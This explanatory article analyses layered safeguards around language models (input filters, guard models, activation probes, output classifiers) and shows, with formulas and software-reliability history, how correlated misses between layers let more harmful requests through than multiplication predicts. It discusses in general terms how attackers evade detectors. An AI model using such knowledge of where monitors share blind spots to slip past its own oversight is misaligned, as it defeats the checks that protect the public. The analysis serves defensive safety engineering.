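# Layered safeguards for language models: shared failures and combined costs

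## What safeguards surround a language model, and why are they layered?

Safeguards are mechanisms that companies put in and around a language model to stop it from giving harmful help. A language model is a neural network that learns from very large collections of writing to produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Some of what it learns could help a person make a weapon or break into a computer system. A company that opens a model to the public needs it to answer ordinary questions but not dangerous ones, and the large developers do not trust any one safeguard to ensure this. Each safeguard is also called a *layer*, and all the layers that a company deploys around one model form its *stack*.

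Many of the safeguards can be separated from the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations of a single model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

### One request from end to end

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. The user might be a parent clearing out a cupboard or someone who intends harm.

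The request first meets an input check, which runs before the model starts to answer. Some input checks are simple rules, such as the perplexity filters listed in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), a comparison of the drawbacks of different defences. These filters flag text to which a language model assigns an unusually low probability. Other checks use a guard model, a separate language model that developers train to classify requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Both kinds can assess only the text. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which proposes a minimal standard for model security, recommends that filters also cover the earlier turns of a conversation, because a user can spread a harmful purpose over several messages. But an input check cannot examine the answer, and with the cleaning question much depends on whether the model gives a warning about which bottles to keep apart or instructions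 for mixing them.

A request that passes the input check goes to the model, often with written instructions from the operator (the company that runs the service). These instructions are themselves a weak safeguard. They require no change to the model, but, as Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Security Modules*, they share the model's context with whatever text an attacker has written.

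The model's own safety training matters more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes it as the first line of defence against misuse. Human raters, or other AI models following written principles, judge the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely, including refusals of harmful requests. Safety training covers every request by default and draws on the whole conversation. However, it gives no separate verdict, because a refusal is just text that the model produces. It is also hard to adjust afterwards, since an operator that builds on another company's model needs more training to add its own restriction. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a partial solution. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it trained that model with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it can switch on for accounts that look risky.

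A third kind of safeguard, the activation probe, can act while the model writes. To produce each token, the model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these to estimate whether the model is producing harmful content. It adds little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Zhang and colleagues stress that a probe's evidence concerns the computation behind a token and is available before the user receives that token. *AI Security Leaderboard* adds that probes are in many cases harder to get past than text filters, since they are tied to the model's own processing of the answer. However, a probe can only detect behaviour that the model represents in its activations, and a guard model may have learned things about dangerous subjects that the protected model did not.

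Steering also acts on the model's activations, but it changes them while the model runs in order to change the model's behaviour. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, therefore classifies it as direct modification of the model, separate from the detectors. When steering works, it changes the answer without raising an alarm that another part of the system could act on.

The output check comes last and classifies the answer, usually with a guard model again. Unlike the input check, it has the answer to examine, but it can classify text only after the model has written it, so the system must either hold the answer back or stop it partway. An answer can also look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes an exchange classifier, which assesses the request first and then the answer in the context of that request,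 a batch of tokens at a time, as the model produces it. The paper comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

Real deployments are more complicated than this path. In higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, a suspicious pattern in the activations pauses the text on its way to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful; the text then resumes or stops. OpenAI also runs a two-tier monitor over the messages in all conversations. A fast classifier picks out those that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower model, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety, sorts them by type of threat and blocks the high-risk answers. Accounts that set off these monitors often enough can face review by further automated systems or by people, and eventually suspension. Acting against an account doesn't undo an answer already given, but it limits how long someone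 can keep trying.

### Two errors and a threshold

A layer can fail in two ways. A *miss* is a harmful request or answer that the layer lets through. A *false refusal* is a harmless request that gets no answer, whichever layer caused it. The usual measure of misses for a whole stack is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful attempts that end in a harmful answer.

A single detector also has a *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless requests that it flags. This can differ from the rate of false refusals, because an operator doesn't have to refuse every flagged request. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement for an earlier pair of models, describes how a less capable model answers requests to Fable 5 that a classifier flags. The parent with the cupboard would still get a reply, but from a somewhat weaker model.

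Most detectors do not give a plain yes or no. They give a score *s*, say between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold *t*. The detector flags everything that scores *t* or more, so the two error rates are

- false-positive rate = P(*s* ≥ *t*, given a harmless request)
- miss rate = P(*s* < *t*, given a harmful request).

Lowering the threshold makes the detector flag more requests, both harmful and harmless, so the miss rate falls or stays the same and the false-positive rate rises. Raising it has the opposite effect. If every harmful request scored above every harmless one, some threshold would give no errors, but in real traffic the scores overlap for questions like the one about cleaners. Moving the threshold therefore only trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both at once, the operator needs a detector that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

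Because harmful requests are rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can flag far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which a hundred are harmful (the numbers are invented, but the proportions are realistic). A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about ten thousand harmless requests, so even if it caught all hundred harmful ones, about 99% of its flags would be wrong.

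Operators and researchers commonly set a detector's threshold according to how many false alarms they can tolerate. They run the detector on ordinary requests, choose the threshold that blocks the share they have decided on, and accept the resulting miss rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set theirs to block 1% of 805 general instructions. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated early versions of their classifiers to a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and chatbots. The chosen rate holds only for traffic that resembles the collection used to set it. A threshold fitted to general chat could block a quite different share of ordinary requests for a customer whose users are all toxicologists.

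*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), which concerns detectors for malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, points out that scores must be calibrated if an operator wants to pick a threshold directly from them. For example, about nine in ten of the requests that score 0.9 should actually be attacks. Otherwise, a threshold that looks strict may give a false-positive rate that the operator didn't intend.

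Developers admit that they sometimes err on the side of false alarms. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had deliberately made the safeguards stricter than ideal so that it could release the model soon, and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them.

Safeguards also take time and computing power, even when they make no mistake. A guard model is itself a language model, and running it on every message costs money. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites the delay and computing cost of text-based monitors as a reason to use probes. Users notice the delay too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before that model's release, warned users that extra safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

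### How several verdicts become one decision

An operator who uses more than one layer needs a rule for when the layers give different results. The simplest is the *any-layer veto*, under which the system refuses a request if at least one layer blocks it. The safety-trained model counts as a layer, so a request that passes every detector still gets no answer if the model refuses it.

Because any one layer can block a request, a harmful request gets through only if every layer misses it, but a harmless one is refused if even one layer wrongly flags it. Adding a detector that judges the same input and leaves the rest of the system unchanged can therefore only reduce the number of harmful requests missed and increase the number of harmless ones refused. Whether the detector is worth adding depends on the size of each change.

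Checks can run in parallel or in sequence. In parallel, they all receive the same input at once, and the user waits for the slowest. In sequence, each starts when the one before it finishes, so the waits add up, although an early refusal makes the remaining checks unnecessary. A cascade is a sequence in which a detector that needs little compute checks every input and passes only suspicious ones to a detector that needs more. A flag from the first detector therefore triggers a second check rather than a refusal.

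Alotaibi and Ahmed emphasise a less obvious difference, which is that some safeguards alter the request, for instance by rewording it or putting safety instructions in front of it. Every later layer in the sequence then works on the altered text. A guard model tested alone on the original requests may perform better or worse behind such a layer, so adding a layer could increase misses.

### The case for layering

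In engineering, *defence in depth* means using several protections against the same accident, so that safety survives if some of them fail. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) set out the argument for applying this strategy to AI, and contrast it with an older hope of finding one extremely dependable technique. They observe that every known technique may fail under some conditions, and that it is doubtful any single one can make failure as unlikely as society needs when the possible harm is catastrophic. Combining techniques seems to solve this problem. In their example, ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in ten billion, if their failures are independent.

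The argument depends on that proviso, which usually rests on an expectation that different methods will make different errors. The expectation seems reasonable, because the safeguards that handle the cleaning question examine different evidence: the request, the activations, and the finished answer. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason operators combine layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that people who stack detectors rarely explain this reasoning, and that researchers who do explain it argue from how different the mechanisms look.

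The best-known image of defence in depth comes from James Reason, who studied human error and accidents. In it, each barrier is a slice of Swiss cheese, and the holes are its weaknesses. A hazard does harm only when the holes in all the slices line up. Reason distinguished two kinds of hole, according to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*. Active failures are the slips and violations of front-line workers. Latent failures arise earlier, in management decisions or flawed design.

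The Swiss cheese model applies imperfectly to language models. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes a medical version in which the holes open and close at random, and which emphasizes chance rather than deliberate action. People who attack a language model act deliberately and can keep trying until they find a place where the holes line up. The idea of latent failures applies rather well, though. If a company's policy omits some category of harm, every classifier that the company trains on that policy may have a hole in the same spot.

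Developers openly endorse defence in depth. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists it among the company's core principles, on the grounds that no single intervention is likely to be the solution and that each safeguard has its own strengths and gaps. It cites aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles as fields that layer their defences so that all of them would have to fail before an incident occurs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes a stronger claim, describing "a safety stack that is more than the sum of its parts". Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind appeals to the same framework in its 2025 account of how it means to prevent misuse.

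According to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI trains the model's handling of dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers and offline safeguards, in order "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training should remove one reason for the layers to make the same mistakes, but others remain. The model and the classifiers are still based on one company's idea of what counts as harmful, and a request that is hard to judge may be hard for both.

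Dung and Mai point out that if all safety techniques fail in the same cases, ten of them protect no better than one. Real sets of safeguards presumably fall somewhere between that extreme and fully independent failures. A guard model, a probe and a safety-trained model work in different ways, but that alone doesn't show how much the requests they miss overlap.

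## How does correlation change the protection that two layers give?

In Dung and Mai's example, ten techniques each fail 10% of the time. If their failures were independent, multiplying these rates would give a one in ten billion chance that all ten fail together. If they always failed on the same occasions, that chance would be one in ten, and an operator would do better with a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

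Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, proposes a seven-layer defence for government chatbots and calculates the chance of an attack passing every layer by multiplying the layers' failure rates. Patil later cautions that three of the layers depend on understanding what a text means, so an attack that reads like ordinary conversation could evade all three. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with invented rates, in which the model refuses 60% of attempts to override its instructions, an input classifier catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%. Multiplying the miss rates of 40%, 30% and 50% gives 6%. The book also describes cases where the product can be wrong, such as when two classifiers miss attacks in the same language, but it keeps the calculation as a starting point because it shows which attacks only one layer can stop.

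The method is defensible as a first sketch, but someone deciding whether to deploy a model needs to know roughly where a real stack lies between one in ten billion and one in ten. For two layers, there is an exact answer.

### The joint miss rate of two layers

Send the same harmful requests to two layers. For each layer, write down a 1 for every request it misses and a 0 for every request it catches. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two miss rates, and let φ, the failure correlation, be the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two columns of ones and zeros. The share of requests that both layers miss is then

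joint miss rate = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + φ × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) )

Alotaibi and Ahmed use this formula for safeguards. It is an identity, so it holds for any two yes-or-no records. The first term is the product of the two failure rates, and the second corrects for dependence. The quantity √(*p*(1 − *p*)) is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no record, which measures how much the record varies between requests. The large square root is the product of the two layers' standard deviations. Multiplying it by φ, which has no units, converts the correlation into a share of requests. The layers fail together more often than multiplication predicts when φ is positive and less often when φ is negative.

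For two layers that each miss 10%, the square root comes to 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 1% plus 9% times φ.

| φ | Requests that both layers miss | Share of the first layer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.3, then, nearly four times as many harmful requests get through as multiplication predicts. The discrepancy grows as the layers get better, so multiplying is most misleading for layers with the low miss rates that operators want. Two layers that each miss 1% would let through 0.01% if they were independent, but at φ = 0.3 they let through about 0.31%, roughly thirty times as much. Almost all of that comes from the second term.

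Alotaibi and Ahmed limit the identity to two layers that judge the same input in parallel. It doesn't apply when one layer receives a request that another has reworded. The two miss rates and φ must also come from the same set of requests, so an operator can't take a guard model's miss rate from one benchmark and a probe's from another, then guess φ.

### When nobody has measured φ

Without φ, the two miss rates still limit the joint rate. Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, set out the limits, which go back to the mathematicians Fréchet and Hoeffding:

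max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂)

The upper limit holds because any request that gets past both layers must be among those missed by the layer that misses fewer. The lower limit matters only for weak layers. If one misses 70% of requests and the other 60%, their misses add up to 130%, so at least 30% of requests must get past both layers.

If two layers each miss 10% of cases, their joint miss rate can be anywhere from 0% to 10% (φ from about −0.11 to 1). If their failures are independent, it is 1%. That is one percentage point above the rate for layers that never miss the same cases, and nine points below the rate for layers that always do. Independence is therefore nearly the best case for two good layers, though people often treat it as the neutral assumption.

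Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed control architecture for high-risk generative AI, proves that if a harmful request succeeds only when every detector misses it, the joint miss rate never exceeds the best detector's, however many detectors there are. Multiplying the individual miss rates gives a smaller figure, but this requires the detectors' misses to be independent. An operator who knows only how each layer performs alone can therefore guarantee no more than the best layer's performance. For Dung and Mai's ten techniques, that guarantee is a failure rate of at most 10%.

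### What the second layer adds

The first layer alone lets through a share *p*₁ of harmful requests. Once the operator adds a second, a request from that share succeeds only if the second layer misses it too. The improvement is

marginal gain = *p*₁ × (1 − probability that layer 2 misses a request that layer 1 missed)

Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that correlation shrinks the gain from a second layer but doesn't eliminate it. The joint miss rate falls as long as the second layer catches anything that the first lets through. In the example above, a second layer still reduces misses from 10% to 6.4% at a strong correlation of φ = 0.6. An operator may well want that reduction, depending on how many requests the layer wrongly refuses and how much computing it uses.

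A correlated second layer can be a better choice than an independent one. Suppose a fully independent detector misses 70% of harmful requests. Adding it to the first layer gives a joint miss rate of 7%, slightly worse than the 6.4% from the strongly correlated layer that misses only 10%. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique whose failures overlap little with those of others to one that fails less but overlaps more. This preference has exceptions because the added protection depends on the second layer's miss rate on requests that the first layer missed, which is affected by both its general quality and its correlation with the first layer.

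In one set of tests on AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, the less accurate layer was the better addition. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks that inspect an agent's proposed action, such as a command, before it runs. Some were judges, which are language models asked for a verdict, and one was a set of 174 fixed rules that search the action's text for patterns. Two judges based on Claude models each missed 59 (10.5%) of the 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.43.

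The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge. But the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from multiplying their separate miss rates. Of that judge's 59 misses, the second judge caught 30 and the rules caught 52, so choosing the second layer by its separate miss rate would have meant adding the wrong one.

This is good evidence that φ matters in practice, but it has limits. The 1.3% is based on seven actions. Yang's formal test detected no dependence between the rules and the judges, but could not establish that they were independent. No attacker was adapting to the checks, and Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

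Yang also added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth. But when Yang placed the enlarged set behind three judges, it caught no more of the actions they had missed than the original set did, because all four judges in the study had already caught everything that the new rules caught on the cloud test cases. In the formula, *p*₂ fell, but the probability that layer 2 misses what the earlier layers missed did not change. By contrast, a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of harmful actions by itself, but still caught two or three of the 19 to 32 actions that got past each set of three judges.

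To make such results easier to compare, Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*. This is the number of independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, that would let through the same share. The formula is ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*), where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. The two judges count as 1.32 layers, and the judge with the rules counts as 2.06. In the example with two 10% layers, a φ of 0.3 gives about 1.4 layers and a φ of 0.6 gives about 1.2. The measure describes overlap relative to the layers' own miss rates, so even two poor layers count as two if they fail independently.

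### Why a low φ can mislead

Two layers must have equal miss rates for φ alone to show how diverse they are. In that case, a value near 0 means the layers have different weaknesses, and a value near 1 means they have the same ones.

Take one layer that misses 3% and another that misses 72%, and suppose that the weak layer misses every single request that the strong one misses. No greater overlap is possible. The joint miss rate is then 3%, where independence would give 0.03 × 0.72, or 2.16%. Putting 3% into the identity and solving for φ gives

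φ = (0.03 − 0.0216) / √(0.03 × 0.97 × 0.72 × 0.28) ≈ 0.11

In general, when *p*₁ is the smaller miss rate, the same step gives the ceiling

φ_max = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / ( *p*₂(1 − *p*₁) ) )

The correlation can be 1 only if the two columns of ones and zeros are identical, which is impossible when one has 3 ones in every hundred and the other has 72. As Pohle and colleagues put it, φ measures how close two events are to being the same event, not how strongly one depends on the other.

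Pohle and colleagues illustrate the problem with records from a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892 and 1893. Of 199 vaccinated patients 2 died, and of 158 unvaccinated patients 19 died, so the death rate was about twelve times as high without vaccination. Yet φ between vaccination and recovery is 0.23, which most readers would take for a weak relationship. They recommend other measures, including one that the ecologist Lamont Cole introduced in 1949. For a positive relationship, Cole's coefficient takes the number of joint cases beyond what independence would predict and divides it by the largest such excess that the two separate rates permit. It runs from 0 at independence to 1 at the greatest possible overlap, and for the smallpox records it is 0.83. Yang's ratio φ/φ_max equals Cole's coefficient whenever φ is positive.

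The rates of 3% and 72% come from one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, in which attacks succeeded on 3% of attempts against a guard model and 72% against a filter that flags improbable text. The correlation (φ) between the two records was 0.110, which looks like near-independence but is about as high as those rates allow. Attackers defeated the filter on practically all of the few harmful tasks on which they defeated the guard model. The figure is fragile because it depends on about nine successes in 300 attempts against the guard model. The attackers also tuned their prompts to each safeguard separately, so the correlation measures whether the safeguards failed on the same tasks, not on the same prompts. Still, a φ of 0.11 from such a pair is not evidence of diversity.

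Rescaling φ solves only part of the problem. For this pair of rates, moving from complete independence to the greatest possible overlap raises Cole's coefficient from 0 to 1, but it raises the joint miss rate only from 2.16% to 3%. The filter could add little protection in either case, because it misses most harmful requests. The book on data governance has a similar case, again with invented rates. When an attacker hides instructions in a document that the system retrieves, an input classifier that never receives the document lowers the attack's success rate only from 80% to 76%, even though the calculation treats the layers as independent. Since complete overlap can remove little protection and an independent layer can add little, the marginal gain is a better guide than either coefficient. It measures what the operator cares about, which is how many harmful requests are stopped.

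### Three or more layers

With two layers, the miss rates and φ determine the joint miss rate exactly. Knowing each layer's miss rate and the correlation of every pair isn't enough to determine it for a larger stack, even when every pairwise correlation is zero.

Suppose three layers each miss 100 out of 1,000 harmful requests, and any two of them have exactly 10 misses in common. Ten in a thousand is 10% of 10%, so every pair is independent and every φ is 0. If all three layers were mutually independent, one request would get past all of them. But ten would get past if every pair shared the same ten misses, and none would if each pair shared a different ten. The pairwise correlations are identical in these three cases, while the joint miss rates are 0.1%, 1% and 0%, respectively.

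If the ten requests that both layers miss are the same for every pair, the third layer misses them too and doesn't reduce the misses below ten. An operator who chose it because it was uncorrelated with each of the other two would pay for it and gain no protection.

Pairwise independence is weaker than full independence, as Sergei Bernstein showed with an early example of three variables. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) gives formulas for how much the resulting probabilities can differ. For three pairwise independent events with a probability of 10% each, the probability that all three occur together can range from 0% to 1%, so the cases above are the extremes.

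The formula for three layers shows where the missing information sits. Write *c*₁₂ for the correction term of layers 1 and 2 in the two-layer identity, and likewise for the other pairs. Then

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*c*₂₃ + *p*₂*c*₁₃ + *p*₃*c*₁₂ + *t*

Here *t* is a three-way term that pairwise measurements do not show. In the example all the pairwise corrections are zero, so *t* alone determines where the result falls between 0% and 1%. With four layers there are four three-way terms and one four-way term, and the number of terms keeps growing with each added layer. In practice nobody will estimate all of them for a stack of seven. It is simpler to test every layer on the same requests and count how many requests get past all of them.

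Small pairwise correlations can also hide a large effect in a deep stack. Eslamimehr considers detectors that fail independently most of the time but may all degrade together under a common condition. If that condition has probability γ (gamma), and the detectors' miss rates are otherwise at most ε₁, ε₂ and so on, then

joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × (ε₁ × ε₂ × …)

The same reasoning applies to ten layers like Dung and Mai's. Suppose that one harmful request in a hundred is of a kind that every layer misses, and that each layer independently misses one in eleven of the rest. Each layer's overall miss rate is still 10%, and the correlation between any two layers is only about 0.09, which few people would worry about. Two layers together miss 1.8%, not far from the 1% predicted by multiplying their miss rates. But all ten together miss 1%, which is a hundred million times the predicted rate,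 and the first three layers provide nearly all of the benefit.

Adding or improving layers shrinks the product but does not change γ. Eslamimehr concludes that if γ is above the failure rate an operator will accept, improving the individual detectors cannot guarantee that rate. The operator has to reduce the common cause itself.

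## What has engineering learned about redundant parts that fail together?

Engineers have long installed spare parts to protect against wear, but a spare of the same design doesn't protect against a design error. Software doesn't wear out, so all its failures come from design errors, and running a second copy of a program adds little protection. In the late 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from one specification, all the programs run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's answer. The researchers hoped, as with layered safeguards, that separate work would lead to different mistakes. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with the idea again because language models have made programs cheap to write.

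### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to check simulated radar echoes against fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The organisers told the students not to discuss the project with one another.

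A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different 200 for each program so that the entry test wouldn't remove the same mistakes from all of them. They ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its output with a heavily tested reference program's. They counted a failure on an input if any of the 241 results differed or the program crashed.

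The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If programs with these individual failure rates had failed independently, we would expect only about 126 joint failures, a tenth of the actual number.

Some pairs were far worse than this average. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of those and 613 others. Multiplying their failure rates predicts less than one joint failure in the million tests. The failure correlation φ for this pair is 0.59, the highest value possible with such unequal failure rates.

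About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, and these were mostly obscure misunderstandings of the problem. For example, a program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. More than one student remembered that an angle of 0° means a straight line but forgot that 180° does too. This mistake made one program fail in 231 cases and another in 37 of the same cases. The specification was clear on this point, so the mistake came from the students.

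A second program was still very useful. The published counts imply that two randomly chosen programs both failed on about 13 inputs in a million, which is about 36 times as many as independence predicts but 98% fewer than the 700 on which a single program failed. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) warn about such averages in *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research. They note that when Knight and Leveson combined the programs in threes with a majority vote, the average system was over ten times as reliable as the average program, but some systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

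### The objections and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise rather than proper N-version programming. They said that the student programmers had followed no prescribed development method, that 200 tests were too few, and that the task was small, with a six-page specification compared with 64 pages in a later UCLA study. That study also found very few identical faults in its six programs.

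In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA programmers were students too, and that the programs in their own experiment failed less often than any for which UCLA had published failure rates. The 200 tests were only an entry requirement, in addition to any testing the students had done themselves. The longer specification prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

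Knight and Leveson's most important answer was that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA study had tested for coincident failures. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, did test for them in 20 programs from four universities, and also found that the failures were not independent (*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*).

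The case against assuming independence is strong because the result was replicated. The size of the effect is less certain, since a tenfold excess of joint failures on one small geometry problem might not carry over to large programs written by professionals. Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence failed for their problem, and that nobody should rely on it in critical systems without further evidence.

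### Why separate work does not make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee published a theoretical explanation, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), a year before the full report of the experiment. It is based on the idea that some inputs are harder than others. The difficulty of an input *x*, written θ(*x*), is the probability that a newly written program fails on it. If a thousand teams each wrote the program, θ(*x*) would be roughly the share of their programs that fail on *x*.

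Suppose two teams work so separately that, on any given input, their programs fail independently. Their joint failure rate can then be derived in three steps.

1. On input *x*, both programs fail with probability θ(*x*) × θ(*x*), or θ(*x*)².
2. Inputs arrive at random, so the overall joint rate is the average of θ(*x*)² over all inputs, written E[θ²].
3. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − E[θ]², so

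joint failure rate = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate of one program, so the first term is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Two programs can therefore fail independently on each input and still fail together more often overall than the first term predicts.

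The same reasoning applies to detectors. Suppose that 10% of harmful requests are hard, and that a detector built in a certain way misses 91% of these but only 1% of the rest. Its average miss rate is 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10%. A second detector, built separately in the same way, would reduce the joint miss rate to 1% if misses were independent. The actual joint rate is

0.1 × 0.91² + 0.9 × 0.01² ≈ 0.083, or 8.3%.

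This happens because 91% of the requests that get past the first detector are hard, and the second detector misses nearly all of those too. The correlation φ between the two detectors is 0.81, although neither influences the other.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula explains the effect better than it predicts it. The joint failure rate is an average over all pairs of programs that teams might have written, so a particular pair can do better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues point out that estimating θ for even one input would require many separately built versions of the same program, which a new project doesn't have.

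### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same process, so the same inputs are hard for both. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller considered teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the variance becomes a covariance:

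joint failure rate = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose each detector from the example has its own set of hard requests. Each set makes up 10% of all harmful requests, and each detector still misses 10% overall.

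| Share of hard requests that the two detectors have in common | Requests that both miss |
|---|---|
| All | 8.3% |
| Half | 4.2% |
| A tenth | 1.0% |
| None | 0.19% |

With no overlap in their hard requests, the pair is five times as good as independence predicts, but sharing just a tenth of them brings the pair back to the independent rate. In Yang's tests, even methods as different as fixed rules and a language-model judge did only about as well as independence predicts.

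The expected joint failure rate of a pair that mixes methods A and B is at most the average of the rates for two A programs and two B programs, because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative. So if an engineer can't tell which method is better, using one of each is on average no worse than using the same method twice. Two A programs might still be the best choice if the engineer knows that A is much better.

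Separation also has drawbacks. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would restrict communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps to catch mistakes in the requirements, which would affect every version of the software.

### The beta factor

The most reliable way to find out how often two parts fail together is to count, but such failures are often too rare for engineers to do this. Aviation rules, for example, allow about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that parts fail independently at such low rates. Even to be 99% confident that a system fails at most once in a thousand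 demands, engineers need about 4,600 tests without a failure, according to Littlewood and colleagues.

Operators of language models are in a better position because their safeguards miss far more often. By the same calculation, stopping about 460 harmful requests in a row supports the claim that a stack misses at most 1% of harmful requests, provided the requests tested are a random sample of those it will face.

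Where direct measurement is impractical, engineers use the beta-factor model of common-cause failure. A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause, such as a flood or a shared power supply, makes several redundant parts fail at once. The beta factor, β, is the share of a part's failures that come from such causes. If each of two parts fails with a small probability *p*, then

joint failure rate ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

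The first term covers the shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If two parts each fail once in a thousand demands and β is 5%, they fail together about once in 20,000 demands. If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million. Nearly all of the joint failures come from shared causes, so even a small β can determine the reliability of the whole system.

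Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, engineers estimate β with a structured checklist. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives the standard's expected range as roughly 0.5% to 5% for diverse programmable electronics.

The beta-factor model can be seen as an extreme case of Eckhardt and Lee's. Like Eslamimehr's bound, it assumes a small share of demands on which every part fails (θ = 1) and independent failures on the rest. This simplification matters little for two parts but can matter a great deal for larger systems. In the earlier example, where each detector misses 91% of the hard requests, ten such detectors would together miss 3.9% of harmful requests. A beta-factor model fitted to the same miss rate and correlation gives 8.3% for ten detectors, almost the same as for two. Data on pairs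 of detectors cannot show which figure is right.

### Language models that review or outvote one another

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the beta factor to AI systems that audit other AI systems. A reviewer and the system it reviews may share, for example, an underlying model, training data, software tools or safeguards. In their formulation, anything shared can make both systems miss the same fault, and β is the fraction of the reviewer's misses that arise this way.

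Their main estimate comes from earlier work on nine language-model judges from seven model families, which together were equivalent to only about two independent judges. In a standard formula from survey sampling, *n* equally correlated judges are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two. Setting this equal to 2 for nine judges gives a ρ of about 0.44. If each judge misses 10% of faults, β is about 0.46, roughly nine times the top of the range in IEC 61508.

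They then assign a β to each degree of separation and calculate what a reviewer would catch, again assuming each system misses 10% of faults.

| Reviewer compared with the system under review | β | Share of the system's missed faults that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, tools and safeguards | 0.90 | 10% |
| Different vendor, model and tools | 0.46 | 51% |
| No shared learned component, with fixed checks that anyone can repeat | 0.05 | 86% |

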